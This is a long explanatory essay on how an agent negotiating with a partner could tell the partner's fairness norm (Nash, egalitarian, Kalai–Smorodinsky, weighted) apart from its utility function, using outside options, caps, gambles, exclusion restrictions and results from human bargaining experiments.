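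The agent could get a definite answer by assuming a particular form for the partner's utility. Chiappori and colleagues criticise the common practice of assuming linear utility when testing the Nash solution. If such a test rejects the Nash solution, the parties might not be following it, or their utilities might not be linear, and the test can't show which. An agent that made the same assumption would conclude that a partner who always takes a third has a weighted norm, even if the partner's norm were Nash and its utility were √x.

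The norm of a partner that always takes more than half is easier to narrow down. Suppose the partner takes 60 out of every 90 units, both disagreement payoffs are known to be 0, and each extra unit is worth no more to the partner than the one before. Then the partner can't have an unweighted Nash norm, because moving one unit from the partner to the agent would increase the agent's gain by about 1/30 and reduce the partner's by at most about 1/60, so the product of the gains would rise.

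The Kalai–Smorodinsky norm is also ruled out, because two thirds of the pie gives the partner at least two thirds of its largest possible gain and the agent only one third of its own. A weighted norm is still possible. An egalitarian norm is possible if each unit is worth only 1/2 to the partner, and a utilitarian norm is possible only in the degenerate case where it permits any split. The agent can therefore learn more about the norm of a partner that always takes 60 units than about the norm of one that always settles for 30.

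## Is the scale of a partner's utility a fact that could be inferred?

According to the double-value explanation, the partner settles for 30 units because each unit is worth 2 to it and only 1 to the agent. The 2 is a comparison between the two parties' utilities, and neither party's own choices depend on that comparison. So the 2 may not be an ordinary fact that the agent happens not to know.

### What choices can show

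The standard theory of choice under risk comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. If the partner's utility from y units is y, it prefers a 50% chance of 70 units to 30 units for certain, because the expected utilities are 35 and 30. If its utility is 2y, the expected utilities are 70 and 60, and it makes the same choice. Doubling a utility function doubles every expected utility, so it never changes which gamble the partner prefers.

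A person's choices between gambles reveal how that person's gains compare with each other, as Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. For example, a partner with utility √y gains more utility from its first 10 units than from going from 40 to 50, so it prefers a coin toss between 10 and 40 units to one between 0 and 50. But no gamble over the partner's own units shows how its gains compare with the agent's.

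*Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) treats a comparison between people as meaningful only if it stays true under every rescaling of their utilities that leaves the available information unchanged. If choices are the only information, "the partner gained as much as the agent" fails this test, because we can double the partner's utility and leave the agent's alone without changing any of the choices.

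Harsanyi distinguishes comparing how well off two people are from comparing how much each would gain from a change. The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions depend only on gains, so they need a common unit of utility but not a common zero.

### Scale and weight

Let v be the partner's gain in units of the pie, and let s be the partner's utility scale, so that its utility gain is s × v. Suppose the partner's norm sets the agent's gain equal to a weight c times the partner's utility gain. The agent's gain is then c × s × v. At 60/30, 60 = c × s × 30, so c × s = 2.

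One solution is s = 2 and c = 1, an egalitarian norm with units worth twice as much. Another is s = 1 and c = 2, a weighted norm with ordinary units. Both predict the same split in every negotiation, over any good, because s and c appear only as a product. They also appear only as a product in a weighted utilitarian norm, which maximises the agent's gain plus c × s × v. Samet (1985), in *An Axiomatization of the Egalitarian Solutions*, notes that a weighted egalitarian solution becomes the ordinary one after a change of utility units, and calls its asymmetry "only apparent".

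In the weighted Nash solution, by contrast, changing the scale of the partner's utility multiplies the whole product by a constant and doesn't affect the split, so a weight of w = 2/3 can't be the result of the partner's scale.

That is why the two explanations in the original example, an egalitarian norm with units worth 2 and a weighted Nash norm with w = 2/3, could predict different splits of another good. But if the weighted norm is instead the rule that the agent should gain twice as much as the partner, the two explanations are equivalent unless something other than the partner's choices fixes a common utility scale.

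An agent can predict the partner's offers from the product c × s alone. It needs s itself for decisions outside the negotiation, such as who should get its ten spare units, but it can infer only c × s from the partner's bargaining.

### Turning one norm into another

Rescaling can also make one standard norm look like another. If we divide each party's gain by its largest possible gain, so that both scales run from 0 to 1, the egalitarian solution on the new scales is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose the partner can receive at most 45 units and the agent at most 90. Each unit is then 1/45 of the partner's range and 1/90 of the agent's, so a Kalai–Smorodinsky partner behaves like an egalitarian one whose units are worth twice as much as the agent's.

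Rescaling the partner's utility can make the Nash split egalitarian and utilitarian as well. Suppose the agent's utility from x units is x and the partner's from y units is √y, so that the Nash split of 90 is 60/30. The agent gains 60 and the partner gains √30, or about 5.48. Multiplying the partner's utility by 60/5.48, about 10.95, makes the gains equal, so the split is egalitarian. It also makes one more unit worth the same to both sides, since 10.95 × 1/(2√30) = 1. No transfer could then raise the sum, so the split is also utilitarian.

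One factor works for both norms because, under the Nash solution, the ratio of a party's gain to the value it places on one more unit is the same for both parties, here 60. Rachmilevitch credits Harsanyi with first proving, in 1959, that such a rescaling exists. Theorists disagree about whether the Nash solution is closer to egalitarianism or utilitarianism. In a later paper, Rachmilevitch reports Brock's argument that the equal ratios make it egalitarian, but finds it closer to utilitarianism in several senses.

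A utilitarian explanation is even easier to construct if it doesn't also have to be egalitarian. Treutlein notes that every efficient agreement maximises some weighted sum of utilities. An agent that could choose the partner's scale after seeing any efficient deal could therefore always describe the partner as utilitarian.

But these rescalings change from one problem to the next. Samet makes this point about the Harsanyi solution, which meets both an egalitarian and a utilitarian requirement in games with any number of players. Its scaling factors depend on the game, while the weights of a weighted egalitarian solution are set in advance. For the partner with utility proportional to √y, a factor of 10.95 works for a pie of 90, but a pie of 360 requires about 21.9. With the factor still at 10.95, the norms would divide the larger pie differently.

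| Partner's norm | Partner's utility | Its share of 90 | Its share of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | √y times any factor | 30 | 120 |
| Egalitarian | 10.95√y | 30 | about 204 |
| Utilitarian | 10.95√y | 30 | 30 |

The utilitarian partner stops at 30 units because any further unit is worth more to the agent. An agent that had learned the shape of the partner's utility from the partner's gambles could therefore tell these three norms apart with one more pie. Similarly, if the partner's storage grew from 45 to 60 units, a Kalai–Smorodinsky norm would raise the partner's share to 36, while an egalitarian partner that values each unit at 2 would still take 30.

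These tests assume that the partner's scale stays fixed, which is reasonable for a single partner with stable tastes but less so across partners. Rachmilevitch proposes interpreting each bargaining problem as possibly involving different people, with utilities already on the right common scale for them. On that interpretation, a factor learned from one partner may be wrong for the next.

### What could fix a common scale?

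Many economists have held that no fact determines how the scale of one person's utility compares with another's. List quotes Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1932 that "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people", and Kenneth Arrow took a similar view. If they are right, there is no answer to whether the partner has unusual units or an unusual weight, although the product of the two still predicts what the partner does.

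The Nash solution seems well suited to this position, since it works without a common scale. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, objects that the solution compares people anyway, because it depends on the ratio of one person's gain from two slices to their gain from one, relative to the same ratio for the other person. But each person's gambles reveal their own ratio, so this comparison doesn't help fix the size of anyone's unit of utility.

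In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Binmore (2009) agrees with Harsanyi and others that rational ethics would have little or no content if utilities could not be compared between people. Although this is a reason to want a common scale, it isn't evidence that one exists.

List agrees with the sceptics that the evidence can't settle these comparisons but denies that this makes them impossible. He compares the problem to translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that rival ways of translating a language can fit everything its speakers do, yet people still translate by relying on long-standing conventions. Similarly, we could treat certain situations as morally equivalent for different people, or assume a fixed link between utility and something observable. The agent could then measure the partner's scale, but it would have to start with one of these assumptions, because bargaining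 data can't establish them.

One possible way to compare two people's utility scales is by the smallest improvement each can notice. According to *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, the limits of human perception make utility functions almost unique, and the economist Francis Edgeworth first suggested using these limits to compare people. If the partner can notice a gain of half a unit and the agent can notice only a whole unit, counting each noticeable step equally makes a unit worth twice as much to the partner. Someone who thinks that noticing smaller gains doesn't necessarily mean benefiting more from them can reject this scale without disputing the measurements.

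Harsanyi proposes to explain differences between people's utilities by psychological characteristics shaped by genes, education and experience. A single "extended" utility function could then take a person's position and characteristics as inputs and give comparable utilities for everyone. We know little about this function, and Harsanyi expects our estimates to go wrong, especially for people from very different backgrounds. But he argues that a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful.

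In a related version, a spectator imagines being in each person's position and ranks gambles over whose life to lead. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, substantially revises this account and describes the ranking Harsanyi relies on as only "supposedly" common to all spectators. Two spectators who disagreed about whether they would rather be the agent with 60 units or the partner with 30 could arrive at different scales. A record of the partner's bargaining doesn't contain these imagined choices, and it is unclear how a spectator would imagine being a partner that is a company.

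### Scales that come from rules

Some theorists derive a common scale from requirements on the bargaining rule. Kalai required that nobody lose when more deals become possible, which leads to the egalitarian solution. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* reports that Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that only the utilitarian solution has time independence. Roughly, this means it doesn't matter whether the parties settle before or after they learn which of several problems they face. Both requirements concern consistency between problems, and both lead to rules that need a fixed exchange rate between the parties' utilities, but neither provides a way to measure that rate.

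In Samet's interpretation, the exchange rate has to come from outside when the edge of the set of reachable payoffs has a kink. Where the edge is smooth, its slope shows how much utility one party must give up for the other to gain a little, which is how the factor of 10.95 arose, but a kink has no single slope. Samet proves that scale invariance is consistent with a certain combination of other axioms in smooth problems but contradicts that combination once kinked problems are allowed. Dropping scale invariance restores consistency and leads to the egalitarian solution, with the comparison of the parties' utilities supplied from outside.

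A rule can also construct its own scale. *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) bases an efficient compromise between two parties on a common numerical scale for their preferences. In their procedure, the parties take turns proposing sets of options from which the other must choose. Treutlein, however, objects that rescaling everyone's utility to have the same variance and then maximising the sum can leave some parties worse off than if they had never compromised.

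Many people simply compare money or physical units. Van Damme and Lang point out that if each extra unit of money adds 1 to both parties' utility, their gains are comparable and dividing them equally is natural. List grants that incomes are straightforward to compare in principle, but adds that they may not be what matters morally. Sixty dollars might matter less to a rich agent than thirty dollars to a poor partner.

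Still, if the partner judges fairness in money, the agent can separate scale from weight. Suppose the agent earns $1 per unit and gets 60 units, while the partner gets 30. If the partner resells each unit for $2, both sides earn $60, and the norm can be egalitarian. If the partner also earns only $1 per unit, the agent earns twice as much, so the norm must favour the agent. A partner that counts physical units would see the split as unequal in both cases, so the agent must also find out which measure the partner uses. Bargaining experiments have examined whether people compare money or chances of winning.

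### Reading an artificial partner's reward function

If the partner is an AI system, the agent may be able to read its reward function, the rule that assigns a score to each outcome. The code could reveal much about the partner, including whether its returns diminish, how it values other goods and what it gets without a deal. It might also seem to reveal the scale of the partner's utility if, for example, it gives the partner 2 points per unit and the agent's own code gives the agent 1.

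If a developer multiplied all the partner's rewards by 10, the same choices would maximise the partner's expected reward, just as the utility functions u and 2u represent the same preferences over gambles. But if fairness meant equal points, the partner's share would fall from 30 units to about 4.3, even though its preferences hadn't changed. The size of the rewards can affect how a system learns, for example by making each update larger, but this effect doesn't show how much the system benefits compared with anyone else.

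The raw reward numbers would matter if the partner's developers had programmed its norm to use them, for instance to equalise the two scores. The agent would then need to read the norm's code as well as the reward function. Even then, multiplying the rewards by 10 and dividing the norm's weight on them by 10 would not change how the partner bargains.

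## Which further observations separate utilities from norm?

An agent that knows its own payoffs and has watched its partner take a third of every pie still has four possible explanations, each pairing a norm with a utility for y units: egalitarian with 2y, Nash with √y, Kalai–Smorodinsky with y^0.369, or weighted Nash (w = 2/3) with y. More deals in which only the size of the pie changes won't tell them apart. The agent has to see the partner choose alone, or bargain with it after something else has changed.

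### A gamble, an outside option and a cap

Suppose the agent offers the partner a coin flip between 0 and 100 units and asks what certain amount it would take instead. The coin flip has half the utility of 100 units. If the partner's utility is y or 2y, the answer is 50. If it is √y, the coin flip has a utility of 5, so the answer is 25. If it is y^0.369, the answer is 100 × (1/2)^(1/0.369), or about 15.3.

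The agent could also change the partner's outside option. Suppose the pie is 90 units and a third party has promised the partner 30 units if the talks fail. Let s be the partner's share.

- Egalitarian norm, utility 2y: the partner gains 2s − 60 and the agent gains 90 − s. These are equal at s = 50.
- Weighted Nash norm, utility y: the partner first recovers its 30 and then gets a third of the remaining 60, which also comes to 50.
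- Nash norm, utility √y: the solution maximises (90 − s)(√s − √30). At the maximum, 90 − s = 2√s(√s − √30), so s is about 57.7.
- Kalai–Smorodinsky norm, utility y^0.369: the agent can gain at most 60, because the partner won't accept less than 30. The agent's fraction of its largest gain is (90 − s)/60, and the partner's is (s^0.369 − 30^0.369)/(90^0.369 − 30^0.369). They are equal when s is about 57.5.

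The promise helps a partner with diminishing returns more. Such a partner settled for a third because its first few units mattered so much to it, and the promise now guarantees it 30 units.

Finally, suppose nobody has promised anything, but the partner has room for only 45 units. The egalitarian, Nash and weighted Nash splits still give the partner 30 units, because that is within the limit. The Kalai–Smorodinsky split changes because the partner's largest possible gain is now the utility of 45 units. The condition becomes (90 − s)/90 = (s/45)^0.369, and the partner's share falls to about 21.5.

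| Explanation | Certain amount worth the coin flip | Share of 90 if the partner has an outside option of 30 | Share of 90 if the agent has an outside option of 30 | Share of 90 if the partner can take at most 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian, utility 2y | 50 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Nash, utility √y | 25 | 57.7 | 20 | 30 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, utility y^0.369 | 15.3 | 57.5 | 20 | 21.5 |
| Weighted Nash, utility y | 50 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

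The agent learns nothing here by changing its own outside option, though that is probably the easiest thing for it to change. Because the agent values every unit equally, an outside option of 30 has the same effect as shrinking the pie by 30 units, and all four explanations predict the same behavior for smaller pies.

The partner's outside option barely separates the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky explanations, and changing its size doesn't help much. With an outside option of 10, the shares under the two explanations are 44.0 and 43.7, and with 60 they are 74.6 and 74.5. Bargaining in whole units would hide these differences. The cap separates the same two explanations by 8.5 units.

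The cap works because it tests the independence of irrelevant alternatives, an axiom that the Nash solution satisfies and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates. Adding deals can also be informative. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) gives a case where enlarging the set of deals raises one player's Nash payoff from 0.7 to 0.8 but lowers the other's from 0.7 to 0.65, which the monotonicity axiom forbids.

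Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, took the same approach with people and tested the axioms instead of only comparing whole solutions. Their data supported independence and rejected scale invariance, an axiom that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions share. An agent could run a similar check on a single partner but would have far fewer negotiations to learn from.

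### Is curvature the same as attitude to risk?

The gamble is informative only if the partner's utility has the same shape when it bargains as when it gambles. Chiappori and colleagues leave open whether it does. Nash's original article and some models of bargaining as a sequence of offers suggest that diminishing returns matter in bargaining because people dislike risk. But diminishing returns could also matter for reasons unrelated to risk.

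If the two shapes differ, the gamble can mislead the agent. A partner might have the weighted norm and value every unit equally when it bargains, but hate gambling. It might then accept 25 units instead of the coin flip. The agent would conclude that the partner had a Nash norm and would expect it to ask for 57.7 units once the partner had an outside option of 30, but the partner would ask for 50.

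The outside option and the cap don't require this assumption. Together they sort the four explanations into the same three groups as the gamble, so an agent that can change the terms of the negotiation may not need the gamble. If the agent uses all three and the results conflict, it has learned that the partner's attitude to risk is a poor guide to how the partner bargains.

The partner's answer to the gamble may also match none of the four explanations. If the partner would take 40 units instead of the coin flip, its utility is roughly y^0.76. A weighted Nash norm with w of about 0.6 would then explain why it takes a third, so both its payoffs and its norm would be somewhat unusual.

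### Egalitarian or weighted Nash?

None of the tests so far separates the egalitarian explanation from the weighted Nash one. If the partner has an outside option of x units, both imply that the agent gains twice as many units as the partner, so P − s = 2(s − x).

A second good can separate the partner's utilities from its norm, as it did in the original example, and the agent can find a suitable one without knowing the partner's utility scale. Suppose the partner will swap one unit of the original good for two units of another good, while the agent would swap them one for one. Each new unit is then worth half as much to the partner as an old one. An egalitarian partner would take 45 out of 90 units of the new good, while a partner with the weighted Nash norm would again take 30. A rule that the agent should gain twice as much as the partner would also predict 45, because the partner's choices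 can't distinguish that rule from an egalitarian norm.

A tighter cap can also separate utilities from norm. Suppose the partner has room for only 20 units. Under the weighted Nash norm, the partner takes 20 and the agent takes the remaining 70. Under the egalitarian norm, 20 units give the partner a utility of 40, so the agent may take only 40 units, and 30 go to waste. A real partner with egalitarian views might let the agent have the spare units, so this test works only on a partner that applies its norm literally.

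A shortage of money has a similar effect. Suppose a seller can make up to 90 units at a cost of 1 each, and each unit is worth 2 to a buyer. If the buyer has plenty of money, the Nash and egalitarian solutions both have it buy all 90 units for 135, so that each side gains 45. If the buyer has only 60 to spend, the solutions differ:

- Egalitarian: the seller makes 40 units, and each side gains 20.
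- Nash: the seller makes 45 units. The buyer gains 30 and the seller gains 15, for a product of 450 instead of 400.

Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2025), in *Bargaining under liquidity constraints*, used this difference in an experiment to compare the weighted Nash solution with Kalai's proportional solution, a weighted version of the egalitarian one. According to the working-paper version, they first estimated bargaining power when buyers had enough money, found it to be 1/2, and then limited the buyers' money. The order matters because a weight estimated in advance can't be adjusted afterwards to make a solution fit better.

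### Finding a hidden disagreement payoff

The four explanations all assume that the partner gets nothing if talks fail. If the agent isn't sure of that, a different pie size can be informative after all. Suppose each unit is worth 1 to the partner and its norm is some version of weighted Nash. Several combinations of a disagreement payoff and a weight then fit a share of 30 out of 90, but they predict different shares of smaller pies:

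| Partner | Share of 90 | Share of 60 | Share of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears a loss of 30, w = 1/2 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Gets nothing without a deal, w = 2/3 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Has an offer of 10, w = 3/4 | 30 | 22.5 | 15 |

Two pies are enough here because a fixed disagreement payoff matters less as the pie grows, while a weight matters equally at every size.

The agent can also learn from failed talks. The partner with an offer of 10 would refuse to bargain over a pie of 8. Chiappori and colleagues prove that if neither disagreement payoff depends on the pie, the parties reach a deal only when the pie exceeds a threshold equal to the sum of one amount for each party. An agent that knows its own amount can subtract it from the threshold to get the partner's. This works for any norm that never leaves anyone worse off than no deal, as long as the parties don't miss deals that would benefit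 both. It doesn't reveal the size of a feared loss, though, because a partner who fears a loss would accept a share of even the smallest pie.

A weight may also come from impatience rather than a view about fairness, and the timing of offers can help the agent detect this. *Identification of Stochastic Sequential Bargaining Models* (Merlo and Tang, 2010) studies parties who take turns making offers while the pie changes in size. It shows that an observer who records the pie's size in every period, the order of the offers and the agreed splits can infer how much each party discounts the future. When the parties' discount rates differ, there can be several equilibria, and the result holds only if every recorded negotiation follows the same one.

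### Exclusion restrictions

So far the agent has compared four specific explanations, each with a known utility function. In practice it wouldn't have such a short list. The general results rely on exclusion restrictions, such as the assumption that a promised payment affects the partner's side of the problem but not the agent's.

Let R₁ and R₂ be the proportions by which one more unit would increase the agent's and the partner's gains, respectively. The Nash solution makes R₁ and R₂ equal. With suitable exclusion restrictions, each proportion depends only on the corresponding party's share and circumstances. Chiappori and colleagues use this separability in their second proposition to derive a test of the Nash solution.

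For example, take the partner with the Nash norm and utility √y, and suppose the agent observes three deals:

1. With no outside options, the agent gets 60 and the partner gets 30.
2. With an outside option of 20 for the agent only, the agent gets 80 and the partner gets 30.
3. With an outside option of 30 for the partner only, the agent gets 60 and the partner gets 78.5.

The first two deals show that R₁ is the same for an agent that gets 60 with no outside option as for one that gets 80 with an outside option of 20. So if both outside options were available and the pie were 158.5, the parties would have to split it 80/78.5. The observer can predict this fourth deal without knowing either utility function, and any other result would refute the Nash solution.

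The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution generally fails this test. The agent's fraction of its largest possible gain depends on that largest gain, which depends on the whole pie and the partner's outside option. So the agent's side of the condition can't be written in terms of its own share and circumstances alone.

But an agent with linear utility can't use the test to rule out a Kalai–Smorodinsky norm. For such an agent, an outside option has the same effect as a smaller pie, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky shares also satisfy the separability conditions. The agent would have to use a cap instead, or make stronger assumptions about how the outside options work.

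Even if the norm is known to be Nash, many pairs of utilities fit the same data, and the fifth proposition of Chiappori and colleagues shows exactly which ones. Applying the same increasing function to R₁ and R₂ gives another pair that fits, provided that both utilities still have diminishing returns. With no outside options, for example, multiplying R₁ and R₂ by 2/3 turns utilities of x and √x into x^(2/3) and x^(1/3).

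Knowing one party's utility and disagreement payoff would remove this freedom, but an observer can also recover both utilities when neither is known. Suppose each party has an outside option that affects its disagreement payoff but not how much it values a share of the pie. In their sixth proposition, Chiappori and colleagues show that, under the Nash solution, the way the split changes with these outside options and the pie determines both parties' utilities and disagreement payoffs. Again, only the units and zeros remain unknown. The result extends to a weighted Nash solution if the weights don't depend on the outside options.

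The reason is that an outside option affects the split differently depending on how quickly the partner's returns diminish. Suppose the partner's utility is y^b. A weighted Nash norm explains why it takes a third of every pie if w = 2b/(1 + 2b), so without outside options the agent can't separate b from w. With an outside option of 30 and a pie of 90, it can:

| Partner's utility | Weight w needed to explain a third | Share of 90 with an outside option of 30 |
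|---|---|---|
| y | 2/3 | 50 |
| y^(3/4) | 3/5 | 53.1 |
| √y | 1/2 | 57.7 |

This gives the agent a measure of the curvature of a utility function that doesn't involve gambling. Chiappori and colleagues suggest using it in an experiment to settle the question about risk. Experimenters would first measure people's risk aversion with lotteries, then have the same people bargain with known outside options, and compare the utility functions estimated from each.

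The exclusion restriction can be wrong. A promise of 30 units might change how much the partner wants its share, for example by using up storage. The agent could sometimes detect this by varying the size of the pie. If the promise affects only the disagreement payoff, its effect on the partner's percentage share should shrink as the pie grows. The partner with utility √y would take 64% of a pie of 90 but only 41% of a pie of 900. If it took 64% of both, the promise would have to be changing something else, such as the value of the agreed shares.

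Chiappori and colleagues also extend their results to bargaining with random influences that the observer can't see. These influences must be unrelated to the outside options once the observer controls for the size of the pie and other shared circumstances. An agent that can set the outside options could meet this condition by choosing them at random.

### Nash or egalitarian, with the partner's utility unknown

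The sixth proposition assumes the Nash solution, but the same kind of data can also test that assumption. Suppose the agent values every unit at 1 and has no outside option, and the partner has an outside option of x. For each norm, we can work out how large the pie must be for the partner to receive a share of s:

- Egalitarian norm, utility V: the agent's gain P − s must equal V(s) − V(x), so P = s + V(s) − V(x).
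- Nash norm, utility U: the agent's gain must equal the partner's gain divided by the value of one more unit to the partner, so P = s + (U(s) − U(x))/U′(s), where U′(s) is that value.

If the partner's outside option rises from 0 to 30, the pie needed for a given share shrinks by V(30) − V(0) under the egalitarian norm, whatever the share is. Under the Nash norm, it shrinks by (U(30) − U(0))/U′(s). If the partner has diminishing returns, this amount increases with the share s, because U′(s) decreases. The two norms can therefore make the same predictions only if U′ is constant, that is, if the partner's utility is linear.

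Here are the predictions for the partner that takes a third of every pie when it has no outside option:

| Partner's share | Pie needed without an outside option | Pie needed with an outside option of 30: egalitarian, utility 2y | Pie needed with an outside option of 30: Nash, utility √y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 120 | 60 | 50.7 |
| 60 | 180 | 120 | 95.1 |

The egalitarian partner needs 60 fewer units in both rows, while the Nash partner needs 69.3 fewer in one row and 84.9 fewer in the other. The agent could run this test without knowing V or U, since it only checks whether the pie shrinks by the same amount each time. If the partner's utility were linear, an unweighted Nash norm would give it half of every pie when it had no outside option, so the two explanations can't coincide for a partner that takes a third.

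There is one more exception if the agent's utility is also unknown. The conditions in the sixth proposition imply that the Nash and egalitarian solutions can explain the same data only if the egalitarian explanation uses linear utilities. The Nash explanation can use linear utilities or ones with constant risk aversion, where a person's willingness to take a bet doesn't depend on how much they have. For example, two equally risk-averse parties of this kind who follow the Nash norm always get the value of their outside options and split the rest equally, as do egalitarian parties with linear utilities.

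A utilitarian norm is easier to detect because it requires only that one more unit be worth the same to both parties, whatever their outside options. If the agent's utility from x units is √x and the partner's is √(x/2), a utilitarian partner takes 30 out of 90 whether its outside option is worth 0 or 20. The partners in the four explanations would all ask for more than 43 if their outside option were worth 20.

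### Testing short records

These results assume that the observer can see how the split changes across a whole range of pies and outside options, but an agent will usually have only a handful of deals. Chambers and Echenique showed that three of the norms fit the same finite records when both parties always get zero without a deal. They also studied records in which the disagreement point is known and changes.

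If both parties always get more than their disagreement payoffs, a record fits the utilitarian norm whenever their shares rise and fall together. Two deals can therefore be enough to reject the norm. Suppose the partner takes 30 out of 90 without an outside option and 50 out of 90 with one. The agent's share falls from 60 to 40 while the partner's rises, which is inconsistent with the utilitarian norm if utilities have diminishing returns.

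The egalitarian norm has much stronger implications. In one of Chambers and Echenique's examples, the first party goes from 0 without a deal to 5 with one, while the second goes from 7 to 8. In another deal, the first party goes from 1 to 2 and the second from 3 to 8. The first party must have gained less in the second deal, because the step from 1 to 2 is only part of the step from 0 to 5. By the same reasoning, the second party must have gained more. Their gains therefore can't have been equal both times, as the norm requires, whatever the utilities are. For longer records, a computer can check for such contradictions by linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities.

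Nash records are harder to check. For every observed share and outside option, the observer has to find a utility level and a value of one more unit that make the proportional gains match in every deal. The unknown numbers appear in ratios, so linear programming doesn't work. Chambers and Echenique suggest using algebraic methods for polynomial equations instead.

Cherchye and colleagues got around this difficulty with approximate tests and tried them on students at the University of Leuven. Each student first made nine choices alone about how to spend tokens on food and drink. Pairs of students then made nine joint choices with ten extra tokens each time, and if either rejected a deal, both got what they had chosen alone. The researchers therefore knew what each student would get without an agreement.

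Of the 48 pairs that always agreed, only 25% to 27% fit the Nash solution exactly, but 92% fit it when the test allowed for errors of 10%. Nearly all randomly generated choices still failed this looser test, which gives some support to the idea that nine deals can be informative. The egalitarian or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution might have fit as well, but the researchers left those tests to later work, so the result doesn't show that the students followed a Nash norm.

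### When could only one theory have produced the data?

A norm that fits all the data can still be the wrong one. Kashaev and Salcedo (2019), in *Discerning Solution Concepts*, call a theory of behaviour discernible if it can explain the data only when the players followed it. They study games in which players act at the same time, such as firms deciding whether to enter a market, so their results don't apply directly to bargaining. But they too want to infer both the players' payoffs and the rule by which the players choose.

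In one example, some markets are profitable for either of two firms alone but not for both together. According to one theory, the more profitable firm enters these markets. According to another, both firms are so cautious that neither enters. The researcher doesn't know how much competition reduces profits, so they can make both theories predict the same pattern of entry by assuming a smaller effect under the first than under the second. The theories still make different predictions about policy. If the government subsidises one firm for serving markets alone, the first theory predicts that more markets will have a supplier, while under the second, fewer could.

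To rule out such cases, Kashaev and Salcedo make two main assumptions. First, each firm has an observed characteristic, such as its distance from the market, that changes only its own profits and varies widely enough. Second, these characteristics affect what firms do only through their profits. With a further assumption about the random part of profits, the researcher can discern any theory under which players make only choices that some reasonable belief about the others could justify. That includes Nash equilibrium, in which each player does the best it can given what the others do (which is different from the Nash solution).

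Knowing the payoffs is neither necessary nor sufficient for identifying the norm. Without assuming that characteristics matter only through profits, a researcher who knew every payoff still couldn't discern Nash equilibrium, except where it makes the same predictions as the weaker theory. The assumption lets a researcher discern whether firms are colluding to maximise their total profit, much as utilitarian bargainers would, even though the data don't determine all of the firms' payoffs.

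For an agent that wants to learn its partner's norm, the corresponding assumption is that an outside option affects the partner's demands only through its payoffs. But a partner promised 20 units by a third party might think that someone with such a promise shouldn't ask for more, and keep taking 30 out of 90. The agent would then see that the partner's share doesn't respond to its outside option, and could easily mistake the partner for a utilitarian.

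## What have bargaining experiments with people shown?

Experimenters can test whether people with better outside options ask for more. Unlike the agent, they choose the payoffs and can assign them at random. If people whose units are worth more keep settling for fewer of them, unusual tastes are unlikely to be the reason, because those people were chosen at random.

### Chips worth different amounts

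Nydegger and Owen (1975), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, paid 60 male students to bargain in pairs, face to face across a table. Each pair bargained once, in one of three conditions:

- A dollar to divide: all ten pairs split it 50/50.
- A dollar to divide, with one player limited to 60 cents: all ten pairs again split it 50/50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have given the limited player 37.5 cents.
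- 60 poker chips to divide, worth 2 cents each to one player and 1 cent each to the other: all ten pairs gave the first player 20 chips and the second 40, so both earned 40 cents.

The third condition reproduces the double-value explanation, because each chip was worth twice as much to one player as to the other. An observer who counted only the chips would have seen ten people in a row settle for a third of them. Nydegger and Owen had expected an equal split of the chips, which both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions require. The utilitarian solution would have given every chip to the player who could get 2 cents for it. Of the four standard solutions, only the egalitarian one fits all three conditions, provided that people measure their gains in cents.

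This reading assumes that a cent is one unit of utility for everyone. According to *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford, game theorists found experiments designed this way unpersuasive. In Nash's theory, every difference between people comes from their utilities, so an experiment that assumes identical utilities can't test the theory fairly.

### Lottery tickets

Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe a design they introduced in 1979 to meet this objection. Two players divide lottery tickets instead of money. Each player has their own prize, and a player with 40% of the tickets has a 40% chance of winning it. A player who loses the lottery gets nothing, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

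If a player's utility is 1 for the prize and 0 for nothing, a 40% chance of the prize has a utility of 0.4 by the definition of expected utility. This is true for both cautious and reckless players, because attitudes to risk only matter when there are at least three possible outcomes. A partner's utility from y tickets therefore can't have the shape √y. Only the utility scale can still vary, depending on how much the partner cares about winning. Tripling the prize changes only that scale, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions predict the same split of the tickets.

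Each player in the 1979 experiment played four games against different opponents. In 11 pairs both players knew both prizes, and in 8 pairs each player knew only their own. The table shows player 1's average share of the tickets minus player 2's, in percentage points.

| Prizes of players 1 and 2 | Limit on player 2's tickets | Nash prediction | Kalai–Smorodinsky prediction | Lead that equalises expected money | Observed, both prizes known | Observed, own prize known |
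|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60% | 0 | 25 | 0 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | none | 0 | 0 | 50 | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 0 | 25 | 50 | 21.6 | 2.5 |

When players didn't know each other's prizes, they split the tickets almost equally in every game. When they did know, the player with the smaller prize got more tickets. Under Nash's theory this knowledge should have made no difference, since the tickets already revealed everything about the players' utilities that the theory uses.

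In the last row, the lead of 21.6 points is close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky prediction of 25. An observer who saw only that game might have wrongly concluded that the players followed that norm, which the results in the second and third rows rule out.

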